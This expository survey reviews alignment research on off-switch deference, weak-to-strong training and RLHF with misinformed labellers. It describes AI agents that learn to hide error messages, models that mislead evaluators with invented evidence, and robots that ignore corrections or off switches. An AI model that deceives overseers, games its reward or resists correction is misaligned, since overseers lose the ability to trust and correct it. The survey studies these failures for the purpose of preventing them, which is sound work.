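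Suppose an action is worth either 10 points or −10, and the robot is 60 per cent sure it is good. Acting at once is worth 2 points on average, and switching off is worth nothing. If the person always judges correctly, waiting for their decision is worth 6 points, because they stop the action whenever it would do harm. If the person is right 80 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 4 points, and at 60 per cent it is worth 2, the same as acting. When the possible gain and loss are equal, a robot that leans towards acting should wait if the person is more likely to be right than it is, and the condition for following a label has the same form.

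Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general condition for the case where the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal curve with mean m and variance v:

gain from waiting = v × S − |m| × C

C is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess, and S measures how steeply the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its value. If the person decides at random, S is zero and the robot only loses by waiting. If the robot is certain, v is zero and it gains nothing by waiting. For example, the researchers say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

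In the researchers' calculations, the person gained most when the robot was exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified, so designers cannot solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. Excessive uncertainty did more harm when the robot had more actions to choose from.

An ordinary reward model has no v, because it gives each answer a single number. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 noisy comparisons and then chose whether to act, do nothing or defer. A robot with only a best estimate of the person's preferences never deferred. Robots that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did, and crude approximations of that uncertainty led to nearly the same decisions as an accurate calculation.

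Forcing people to choose can also make them look less reliable than they are. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), by the same researchers, considers a person who cannot rank two answers but has to pick one. If asked again, she may pick the other. A robot that assumes people can always rank their options will mistake this for poor judgement and have less reason to defer to her.

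### Reasons to distrust the robot's confidence

The case for waiting is weaker when the robot and the person know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant with code to delete a user's files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. The table shows what running the code is worth in each of four equally likely cases.

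| User's system | Code for old version | Code for new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best rule is to allow the code on the new version only, which is worth 1 point on average. If the assistant runs code for the old version without asking and asks only about code for the new one, the average rises to 1.75. The user makes no mistakes in this example, and the gain comes from the assistant knowing that code for the old version can do little damage. Garber and colleagues also find that giving the person more information can make the best assistant defer less often, so better-informed labellers would not necessarily produce a more deferential system.

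Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that an AI that defers because it is uncertain may prefer to learn its aim by observing people, and that once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. The simulated robot of Milli and colleagues ended in much the same state, following only the orders it already agreed with. This does no harm if the robot has learned the right aim, but if it has settled on a wrong one, it ignores corrections when they are most needed. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an AI might not value learning, and that even one that does cannot be certain of learning people's actual preferences.

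Carey shows how much harm a wrong model can do. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky one worth either 2 points or −50, with equal probability. In one robot out of ten, a programming error reverses a sign, so the robot values the −50 outcome at 54. It then takes the risky action whatever the person says, because it values that action above the safe one in both cases. In 5 per cent of all games, a robot with this error gets the −50 outcome, which lowers the average score by 2.5 points, more than all the other games can add. An off switch does not help if the robot decides whether to obey it. A switch that works regardless of the robot's beliefs raises the average to 0.9 points, but only if the robot cannot bypass it.

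Carey concludes that the mechanism for stopping a system should be small and simple, and should not depend on the rest of the system working. For training on labels, the nearest equivalent is a check that does not use the reward model, such as new judgements by people who can halt the training.

### Who decides that a departure was justified

In the simulations, the researchers know θ and can check whether the robot was right to disobey, but in practice the robot judges this with the same model that led it to disobey. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that a machine should refuse a command only if it can give reasons, and that the user should often have the last word. The paper sorts refusals by who may overturn them.

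| Reason for refusing | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
| Danger to the user | Yes |
| Danger to surroundings, including other people | No |
| Danger to the machine | In an emergency |
| Unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| Inefficient | In an emergency |

Slavkovik and colleagues would require a user who overrides a refusal to show authority to do so and accept liability for the result. For ethical and legal objections, they also want a structured dialogue between user and machine. They rule out overrides where bystanders are in danger, because those people cannot consent to the risk. The same argument applies to one of their examples of an ethical refusal, an assistant that will not send phishing emails, because the recipients have not consented either. Yet the user could override that refusal under the table's rules. They wrote a position paper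 and have not built or tested such a machine.

Most of these machines' refusals are open, so the user knows the order was not followed. The robot in Milli and colleagues' model does something else without any notice. A policy trained on labels departs from them even less visibly, because a labeller whom the others outvoted is never told, and the reward is a single number that contains no reasons.

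Developers could let labellers challenge some of these departures by sending them a sample of their own outvoted pairs, along with the facts that count against their choices. If a labeller changes her mind, the policy probably matched her intent better than her label did. If she stands by the label and can explain why, her reason may be the missing feature. Developers should also show some labellers equally confident arguments against labels known to be right, to find out how many people give in to any objection that sounds well informed.

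## A strong model trained on a weak labeller's judgements

The robot in Milli and colleagues' simulations could learn what the person wanted only from that person's orders. A large language model already has a great deal of knowledge from pretraining, so it might correct the mistakes of less knowledgeable labellers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by training a large model on a small model's labels. They wanted to imitate a problem that people may face later, when they have to supervise systems whose work they can't check, such as a million lines of complicated code.

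They trained the small model on half of a dataset with correct labels and had it label the other half. The student learned from those labels. A copy of the large model trained on the correct labels gave the ceiling, and the result was the share of the gap that the student closed:

share recovered = (student − weak labeller) / (ceiling − weak labeller)

Each term is an accuracy. A share of 0 means the student did no better than its labeller, and 1 means it did as well as if every label had been correct. In a side experiment on recognising objects in photographs, the weak labeller was right 56.6 per cent of the time, the student 64.2 per cent and the ceiling model 74.9 per cent. The student closed 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap, or 42 per cent.

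### Language tasks, chess and human comparisons

The main experiments used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family. Training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest. The language tasks were 22 sets of yes-or-no questions on topics such as common sense, ethics and the sentiment of a text. On these tasks, students nearly always beat their labellers. They recovered more than 20 per cent of the gap even when the labeller was far smaller, and the largest students often recovered more than half.

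In chess, the models had to find the best move in a puzzle. Students recovered over 40 per cent of the gap when the labeller was nearly their own size, but almost none of it with the smallest labellers. With the same labeller, larger students recovered a smaller share. Some large students trained by very weak labellers did worse than the same model with no training on puzzles. Results improved when the weak model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labelled puzzles for the next. This method brought only small gains on the language tasks and none on reward modelling.

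"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested reward modelling on the human comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models. A small reward model gave each pair a soft label, and a larger model was trained on those labels. The larger model usually recovered about 10 per cent of the gap in accuracy between the small model and a large model trained on the human labels. It almost never recovered more than 20 per cent, even when the two models were close in size.

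This result is the closest of the three to RLHF, and the weakest. It also measures something narrower than whether a student can correct its labellers, because the "correct" label was whatever a person had chosen. A student that followed the person's intent where the label was a slip would have been marked wrong. Burns and colleagues also trained no policy on these reward models, so they don't know how well the models would withstand overoptimisation.

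They do not explain why reward models did so much worse. One clue is that the share rose by 10 to 20 points when they first trained the student on the text of the prompts and answers, without any labels. The student may therefore have had some relevant knowledge that the labels alone did not bring out. Even with this extra step, and with training stopped at the best moment, the share reached only 30 to 40 per cent.

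### Why a student copies some errors and not others

With unlimited data, the training loss is lowest when the student reproduces all the labeller's judgements, including the mistakes. The share of the performance gap recovered is then zero. The student can improve on the labeller only if training fails to make it copy the labeller exactly.

A strong student may not copy all of a weak labeller's mistakes, partly because of what it already knows. If its pretraining already separates true answers from false ones, the labels only have to indicate which distinction the task is about. Burns and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on correct answers to read the student's internal activity. The classifier was right 72 per cent of the time before the student was trained on the weak labels and 78 per cent afterwards, so the flawed labels had made the right answers easier to find inside the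 model. Training the whole student on correct labels gave 82 per cent. Larger students also agreed less with the labeller's mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to memorise them.

The pattern of the errors also matters, as it did for simulated labellers. In one test, the labeller used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could imitate it perfectly and hardly improved on it. With the same number of errors placed at random, the student became far more accurate than its labels. When the wrong labels fell on the longest questions, students learned that rule very quickly.

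The third factor is how long the student trains. When it was much larger than the labeller, its accuracy often rose and then fell well before the end of its first pass through the data, as it began to learn the labeller's errors. Stopping at the peak would have added about 5 points to the share recovered in reward modelling and 15 points on the language tasks. Finding the peak requires correct labels, but developers who have only the weak labels can stop when the student's agreement with them is highest, which gained about 5 of the 15 points.

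In their most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made copying trivial by adding a sentence to every question that stated the weak labeller's verdict. The share recovered fell from about 20 per cent to 0.2 per cent. They say their results may be too optimistic for human labels, partly because pretraining on human writing may make people's mistakes much easier to predict than a small model's.

### Letting the student keep its own answer

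To discourage copying, they added a term to the loss that favours the student's own answer. For a yes-or-no question, let f be the student's probability of "yes" and w the weak labeller's. Let f̂ be the student's answer rounded to 1 or 0, with the cut-off placed so that half the questions in each batch count as "yes". The loss is

loss = (1 − α) CE(f, w) + α CE(f, f̂)

where CE(f, p) = −p log f − (1 − p) log(1 − f), the same loss as for a soft label p. The two terms combine into one soft label, (1 − α) w + α f̂, a mixture of the labeller's answer and the student's. The table gives this target when the student's own answer is "yes".

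| Labeller's probability of "yes" | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 32.5% | 55% | 77.5% |
| 40% | 40% | 55% | 70% | 85% |
| 90% | 90% | 92.5% | 95% | 97.5% |

α rose steadily over the first fifth of training, from 0 to a final value of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. With the smallest labeller and the largest student, the extra term raised the median share recovered on the language tasks from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent, and the student copied fewer of the labeller's mistakes. For smaller students, the extra term made results slightly worse.

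Once α reaches 0.5, no label can move the target to the other side of 50 per cent from the student's own answer, however sure the labeller is. For the largest students this happens after about 13 per cent of training. From then on, a wrong answer can change only if training on other questions shifts it. The method therefore entrenches a mistake whenever the student starts out wrong, for example because its pretraining text repeated a popular misconception, and the early labels fail to correct it. It helps only if the student is right more often than the labeller where they disagree, which probably explains why it worked best when the difference in size between them was largest.

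Burns and colleagues report gains from this loss on questions with a correct answer. In a reward model, it would turn close calls into strong preferences for whichever answer the student leans towards. Suppose the labeller accurately estimates a 55 per cent probability that people prefer A to B. If the student leans towards A, then at α = 0.75 the target rises to 89 per cent and the reward gap from 0.20 to 2.07. If it leans towards B, the target falls to 14 per cent. At β = 0.1, with a reference policy that writes both answers equally often, the policy would write A almost every time in the first case and almost never in the second.

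### Weighting each label by the labeller's confidence

Developers can also use the labeller's confidence instead of the student's. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, fitted a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters to 30 per cent of a set of human comparisons. It labelled the remaining 70 per cent, and a student with 7 billion parameters learned from those labels through DPO. If s is the small model's score, c the answer it chose and d the one it rejected, the weight on the pair's loss is

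weight = 2σ(s(c) − s(d)) − 1

This is the factor from the geometric method for soft labels, applied to the whole loss instead of the reward gap. It is 0.2 when the labeller is 60 per cent sure and 0.9 when the labeller is 95 per cent sure.

The main measure was how often another reward model scored the student's answer above one the student gave before preference training. The table compares the method with DPO trained on human labels for the entire dataset.

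| Comparisons | All human labels | Weighted weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Helpfulness | 58.5% | 70.8% |
| Both together | 72.7% | 75.2% |
| Reddit summaries | 63.4% | 64.4% |

The student thus appears to do better with 30 per cent of the human labels than with all of them. This is surprising, because the small model agreed with held-out human labels only about 63 per cent of the time. The result may be partly due to the small model smoothing out random errors in the human labels. The students made five passes over their labels, enough to memorise such errors, whereas the small model's labels follow a consistent rule.

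There are good reasons to doubt the size of the advantage, however. An older method in the comparison took its labels from a small model that agreed with people 52.6 per cent of the time on the combined data, barely more than chance. The 7-billion-parameter student trained on those labels still scored 72.0 per cent, against 71.1 per cent for human labels on the same pairs. If such poor labels hardly change the score, it is weak evidence of how well a student serves the people who gave the human labels. Each result also comes from a single run, and what seems to be the same human-label condition scores 61.8 per cent elsewhere in the paper. Before DPO, each student had also trained on the answers its own labeller preferred, so the students may have started DPO at different levels.

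The evidence that confidence itself helps is better. In one series of runs on the combined data, the student scored 63.2 per cent when trained on all the weak labels and 71.3 per cent when trained on only the most confident 30 per cent. That seems to contradict Stiennon and colleagues, whose reward model became less accurate without the unsure labels. Label quality may explain the difference. Burns and colleagues also found that keeping only the most confident labels helped when about 60 per cent of the labels were correct, but not when 70 to 80 per cent were. About 60 per cent of the small model's labels were correct, compared with probably 70 to 80 per cent of those in the summary study.

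Confident labels also tend to come from easy pairs. When Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles with correct answers, accuracy rose on the whole test set but not on the hardest puzzles, where it sometimes fell slightly. Weighting labels by confidence may have the same drawback.

The weight also doesn't limit how far a doubtful label can push the policy. If 55 per cent of people prefer the longer answer in 100 similar pairs, a small model that has learned this preference exactly will choose the longer answer in all 100, each with a weight of 0.1. Disagreement between people's labels would have kept the reward gap near 0.20. Because the small model's labels all agree, training keeps widening the gap towards certainty that the longer answer is better, and the low weight only slows this.

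The method failed when Afzali and colleagues used the small model as a reward model to judge new answers during training. A 3-billion-parameter student scored 55.1 per cent on the combined data, compared with 85.3 per cent when trained with a purpose-built reward model. On Reddit summaries it scored 46.2 per cent, so training had made it worse. The confidence weights did not prevent this, because the small model had learned them from older answers that looked quite different. The weights also only partly reduced the harm from bad human labels. As the share of deliberately harmful labels in the small model's training data rose from 5 to 20 per cent, the student's harmlessness score fell from 69.3 to 65.1 per cent with the weights and from 70.1 to 62.2 per cent with the older, unweighted method.

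### Checking the weak labels against a few human ones

A labeller's confidence says nothing about biases that the labeller doesn't know it has. Human labels on some of the same pairs can reveal them. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, work out how much to rely on such a check when human labels are few and model labels plentiful. In each training step, they compare the direction given by the human labels with the direction given by the model's labels on the same examples, and add a fraction a of the difference as a correction. Setting a = 1 removes the bias on average but brings in all the random variation of a small sample. With a practically unlimited number of model labels, the expected squared error is smallest at

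a = B² / (B² + S/n)

B is the size of the bias, n is the number of human labels in the step, and S/n is the random variation that remains when a = 1. If B² = 0.01 and S = 1, the best correction is 9 per cent of the measured difference with 10 human labels, 50 per cent with 100 and 91 per cent with 1,000.

Accepting some bias is therefore sensible when the alternative is a noisy correction. With 100 human labels, doing so halves the expected squared error compared with the full correction. But the calculation treats the human labels as the truth, so B excludes any systematic error that people and the model share. In practice, B must also be estimated from the same few human labels.

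### Reasoning models trained on wrong answers

Some student models can still learn from far worse labels than these. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained language models on problems with a reward of 1 for matching the answer key and 0 otherwise. They replaced some of the correct answers in the key with the model's own most common wrong answer.

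Most models did nearly as well with up to 30 per cent of the answer key corrupted as they did with a clean key. Beyond that, the results depended on the model and the subject. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70 per cent of the key wrong, while Llama models deteriorated in both subjects at 50 per cent. Qwen models also deteriorated at 50 per cent on graph problems, which are rare in pretraining data.

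In mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast whatever the share of wrong answers in the answer key, so it was evidently fitting wrong answers as easily as right ones. Rahman and colleagues trace this to Llama's reasoning, which often didn't justify its final answer even when that answer was correct. This suggests that Llama was memorising answers. The variety of a model's answers did not predict this, since Llama's were more varied than Qwen's.

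The researchers gave a Llama model with 3 billion parameters further pretraining on 52 billion tokens (word fragments) of mathematical text, then trained it on worked solutions that included the reasoning. The model could now improve even when 70 per cent of the answer key was wrong. Worked solutions without the extra pretraining brought no meaningful gain at that error rate. How well a model can learn from bad labels thus seems to depend heavily on what it has already learned.

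They also tried training without an answer key. Rewarding a model for its own certainty made performance collapse in every setting. The confidence loss carries the same entrenchment risk, but there the labels limit it. Rewarding agreement with the majority of the model's own answers worked only for Qwen models specialised in mathematics. A general Qwen model improved in science at first, but collapsed after about 500 steps as it converged on a single output.

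Mathematics is an easier test than reward modelling, where a tolerance of 70 per cent wrong answers would be remarkable. Sound reasoning earns the reward on every problem with a correct key, but with wrong keys a different mistake is usually rewarded each time, so no single bad method earns all the rewards. A biased preference is much easier to learn. If labellers are drawn to length, the rule "write more" fits their errors on every topic, from sleep to student grants, and is simpler than the standard they meant to apply. Some of the tolerance may not come from learning the correct part of the key. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier reports that random or incorrect rewards sometimes work as well as correct ones, which suggests that training can bring out abilities a model already has, almost regardless of the key.

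In mathematics, researchers can also mark the student's answers. When a student trained on preferences differs from its labels, researchers can usually compare it only with other labels or another reward model, which may share the original bias. If the student writes the short answer about sleep where most labellers chose the long one, it may have corrected their error or it may have a different bias.

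## Labellers who are confident and wrong

Suppose an AI agent installs software on a user's computer, and labellers compare two runs by reading their logs. The first log shows an error message. The same error occurred in the second run, but the agent had switched error messages off, so the log shows no error. Most labellers will prefer the second run, and would choose it again if asked. Their labels agree, although none of them knew that the error had occurred in both runs.

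Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) use this example in *When Your AIs Deceive You* to study labellers who see only part of what happened. They expect the problem to grow as AI systems do more work in the background and produce output that takes longer to check.

### Scoring what the labeller believes

In their model, the labeller sees an observation, such as a log, and assigns a probability to each sequence of events that might have produced it. The observation's value to the labeller is the average true reward of those sequences, weighted by their probabilities. The labeller then chooses between two observations according to the Bradley–Terry formula. This labeller knows the true reward function and lacks only knowledge of which events occurred.

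If the same events always produce the same log, an ordinary reward model trained on unlimited labels gives each sequence of events the value that the labeller puts on its log. The trained policy therefore does whatever makes the log look best to the labeller.

In the paper's example, an agent has installed a graphics driver and can now try to add CUDA, a package for computing on graphics cards. The attempt succeeds half the time, and success produces the same message whether or not the agent has turned off error messages. An empty log means that the agent either skipped CUDA or tried, failed and hid the error. The labeller thinks these are equally likely. The paper's results imply that a hidden failure is 6 points worse than skipping, so an empty log looks 3 points worse than skipping to the labeller. To complete the example, suppose that a visible failure is 5 points worse than skipping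 and a success is 10 points better.

| Agent's choice | True average reward | Average reward as it looks to the labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Skip CUDA | 0 | −3 |
| Install, errors shown | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Install, errors hidden | 2.0 | 3.5 |

The agent should install CUDA and show any errors, but training on these labels teaches it to hide them.

The labels give little sign of how unsure labellers were about the facts. The next table shows how often labellers would prefer an empty log to an error message, depending on how suspicious they are.

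| Probability the labeller gives to a hidden failure | Apparent value of an empty log | Labels favouring the empty log |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.6 | 99% |
| 50% | −3.0 | 88% |
| 80% | −4.8 | 55% |
| 90% | −5.4 | 40% |
| 100% | −6.0 | 27% |

The labeller in the second row thinks the two possible events are equally likely, yet 88 per cent of the labels agree. Doubt about the facts changes the average value the labeller assigns to the log, and the labels reflect only that average. The most trusting labeller gives the most consistent labels. The policy is rewarded for hiding errors as long as the labeller thinks a hidden failure is less than 83 per cent likely.

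### Two ways to look good

Lang and colleagues measure how far the labeller overestimates or underestimates a policy's reward on average, and compare the trained policy with the best one by true reward. They define two failures:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy raises the average overestimate and looks better to the labeller.
- Overjustification: the policy lowers the average underestimate but earns less true reward.

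Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. Hiding CUDA errors is deceptive inflation because it raises the labeller's average overestimate from 0 to 1.5. The labeller overestimates each hidden failure by 3 points, and half of all attempts fail.

Their example of overjustification concerns NumPy, a package of mathematical tools. By default, a successful installation leaves no message, so an empty log means that the agent either succeeded or skipped the step. The reported results imply that success is worth 5 points more than skipping. A labeller who thinks success has only a 10 per cent chance values the empty log at 0.5 points. The agent can prove its success by printing a long log, which users dislike. If the long log lowers the value to the user by 1 point, a success with the log is worth 4 points, and the labeller values it correctly. The policy learns to print the log, and the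 user loses a point each time for proof of work that the agent would have done anyway. If the labeller instead gives success a 90 per cent chance, the empty log looks worth 4.5 points, and the policy learns to skip NumPy.

Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student spending a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps. The supervisor learns more about the work but can't help with it.

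They prove that at least one of the two failures occurs whenever the policy that looks best is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not look best. The argument is short. For any policy,

apparent reward − true reward = average overestimate − average underestimate

The trained policy has a higher apparent reward than the best policy and a lower true reward, so the gap between apparent and true reward is larger for it. That gap equals the labeller's overestimate minus their underestimate, so either the overestimate has risen or the underestimate has fallen. A higher overestimate combined with the higher apparent reward is called deceptive inflation, and a lower underestimate combined with the lower true reward is called overjustification. The result also applies to direct preference optimisation, because removing the reward model does not give the labeller any more information.

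### Working back from beliefs to rewards

Developers could correct for a labeller's beliefs if they knew what those beliefs were. Suppose they know that the labeller gives a hidden failure a 50 per cent chance, and they have learned from other comparisons that skipping is worth 0. If the empty log has an apparent value of −3, then a hidden failure is worth −6.

This does not always work. Two sets of true rewards are indistinguishable if they give every observation the same average under the labeller's beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant, this is the only ambiguity left when developers know the beliefs and have unlimited labels. In the CUDA example, a success looks the same with error messages on or off. If the labeller thinks both equally likely, the labels fit a reward of 10 for each, but they fit 0 with messages on and 20 with messages off just as well. A reward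 model that learned the second pair would still teach the agent to hide error messages.

The ambiguity disappears in the NumPy example. The labels leave only one way to change the rewards of whole sequences without changing any choice, and no set of rewards for individual steps can produce that change.

Lang and colleagues tested the correction with simulated labellers in four versions of the two examples. Training that took the labeller's beliefs into account found the best policy in three versions, and ordinary training found it in none. The correction failed in one version of the CUDA example because of the ambiguity. The other CUDA version had the same ambiguity, and the researchers attribute the success there to luck. They also give a case in which rewards that fit the labels perfectly lead to a worse policy than ignoring the labeller's beliefs would.

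Where there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the labeller's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the rewards. But the method needs the labeller's probability for every course of events that could lie behind each observation, and Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people do not form such beliefs about complex tasks.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace these probabilities with a short list of features. A labeller believes that each feature is present to some degree, and the score is the sum of these degrees, each multiplied by the value the labeller puts on the feature. If a labeller gives 4 points to the clip of the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object, because they believe it did, the developers should credit those 4 points to grasping. The clip itself should then get no points, because the hand was empty.

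The labels determine the value of every possible behaviour if the labeller's beliefs vary enough from one observation to another. If the labeller always believes that grasping and lifting happen together, the labels fix only the sum of their values, and a policy might learn to lift without grasping or to grasp without lifting. Developers can use a different list of features from the labeller's if a linear formula translates it into the labeller's list in a way that fits the labeller's beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest obtaining such a list from the internal representations of a large pretrained model. Their paper is theoretical, and they leave the practical test to later work.

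### Evaluators with three or ten minutes

People can also lack facts because they have no time to look for them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often people accepted wrong answers from language models before and after RLHF.

In the reading task, a model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words, so nobody could have read one properly in that time. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Each task used 250 questions, and no evaluator saw the same question twice.

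The researchers trained two versions of the reading model, one with a reward model based on people's judgements of such arguments and one with a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated the simple tests that evaluators wrote. The table's last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

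| Task and reward | Evaluators' errors before | Errors after | Wrong answers accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, evaluators approved more answers, an increase of 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more often correct. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance. The evaluators had not become lazier, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs than before. The reading models learned to support wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. Models trained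 on actual correctness misled people far less often.

Evaluators also stated how confident they were. After the model was trained, they accepted more wrong answers with 100 per cent confidence on the reading task, while on the programming task the increase was mainly at 75 per cent. Wen and colleagues advise caution about these results because their payments discouraged people from admitting doubt. On the programming task, an evaluator who was guessing would earn $5 on average by claiming complete confidence, $3 by claiming 75 per cent and $2 by admitting to being unsure. The payments were the same before and after training, so they do not explain the change, but the stated levels are not a reliable measure of how sure people were.

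### What the models could not read

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the training code and found that it cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained the information needed to answer. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the passage. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it can raise its reward only by sounding convincing.

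Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward, but they used the full passages and a newer language model, and made some other changes. Accuracy rose during training from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original study it had stayed near 50. When they cut the text again but kept the newer model and the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The newer model or the other changes must therefore explain part of the difference, although they attribute the original effect entirely to the missing text.

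They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators or rerun the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions had also been cut. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, since real evaluators can't check everything either. But Wen and colleagues do not mention this in the original paper, and they present the training as ordinary practice. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much ordinary training misleads people, but better evidence of what happens when the source of the reward cannot check the facts, which is the situation Lang and colleagues analyse.

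### What the labeller thinks the agent can do

A labeller may see everything that happened and still be wrong about what will happen next. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road far from the edge. A labeller watches a clip of each drive, and both go well. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but the trained policy will not reproduce the clip perfectly, and a small mistake on that road sends the car over the edge.

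In a simplified version, suppose the safe road is worth 0, and the risky one leads to a point where the right move wins 1 and the wrong move loses 1. A labeller who assumes the agent will drive perfectly values the risky road at 1 and prefers it. If the trained agent will make the wrong move 60 per cent of the time, the risky road is worth 0.4 − 0.6, or −0.2, and labelling the safe road as better produces the better policy. The best label therefore depends on what the agent will be able to do after training.

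Dandekar and colleagues define the best beliefs for a labeller as those whose labels, on a given set of pairs, lead to the best trained policy. Assuming that the agent will behave ideally is right if labels are unlimited and error-free and the agent can carry out the best policy. That assumption may be wrong if labels are few or the agent cannot do everything asked of it. For a simple case with error-free labels, they prove that misjudging the value of an action by δ lowers the policy's total reward by at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the weight given to each later step relative to the one before. At γ = 0.9, the loss is at most ten times the misjudgement.

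The test used a grid with a goal and two cliffs. The agent moved at random some of the time, and the simulated labellers assumed a rate of random moves that might be wrong. The table shows the average return of the trained policy.

| Rate the labeller assumed | Agent never random | 10% random | 30% random | 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
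| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Assuming the correct share of random moves gave the best result in three of the four columns. The exception was the agent with 10 per cent random moves, which did best when labellers assumed none. With 30 or 50 per cent random moves, labels that assumed ideal behaviour taught the agent to walk too close to the cliffs. The agent lost 1.1 points when labellers assumed it was perfect but half its moves were random, and 4.5 points when they assumed half its moves were random but it was perfect. These figures suggest that a labeller who is unsure of the agent's ability would not do well to assume the worst.

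To test whether real labellers think this way, the researchers asked people to choose between pairs of simulated drives, one faster and one more cautious, all of them legal. Beforehand, one group watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Each group had 46 people after attention checks. Those who had seen the crashes chose the cautious drive more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

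The analysis used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence, to exclude careless ones, so a single crash video changed labels that any confidence filter would have kept. The video may have made people more cautious about driving in general, but their written comments about the car's skills were also more critical.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing labellers samples of the current policy's behaviour before they choose. The samples must be representative, because a selection that hid the policy's failures would influence labellers just as much.

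### Why measures of doubt miss these labels

Confidence weights make the CUDA example worse. The trusting labeller prefers the empty log 99 per cent of the time, so Afzali and colleagues' method, applied to correctly fitted gaps, would give that labeller's label a weight of 0.98. A labeller who knew about the hidden error would prefer the error message only 73 per cent of the time, so their label would get a weight of 0.46. The misinformed label would count about twice as much as the informed one.

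Penalising uncertain rewards does not help either, because reward models trained on these labels will all give an empty log a high score. The robot with a missing feature could at least detect orders that didn't fit the features it had, but here the labeller is the one missing a fact, and the labels are consistent with each other.

As with a shared misconception, asking more people can increase the error rate. If every wrong answer in the first row of the evaluators' results was equally convincing and evaluators judged independently, a majority of three would have accepted 72 per cent of wrong answers after training, while one person would have accepted 65 per cent.

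Only information from outside the labels can expose such errors. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many judgements of partial records with a few judgements of full ones, which take more work. They also suggest letting labellers query the policy about what it did, though getting reliable answers is an unsolved problem. If labellers are misinformed about 5 per cent of pairs, checking just 100 random pairs against the full record has a less than 1 per cent chance of missing the problem entirely. The pairs must come from the current policy, because pairs from an earlier policy that had not yet learned to hide its errors would pass the check.
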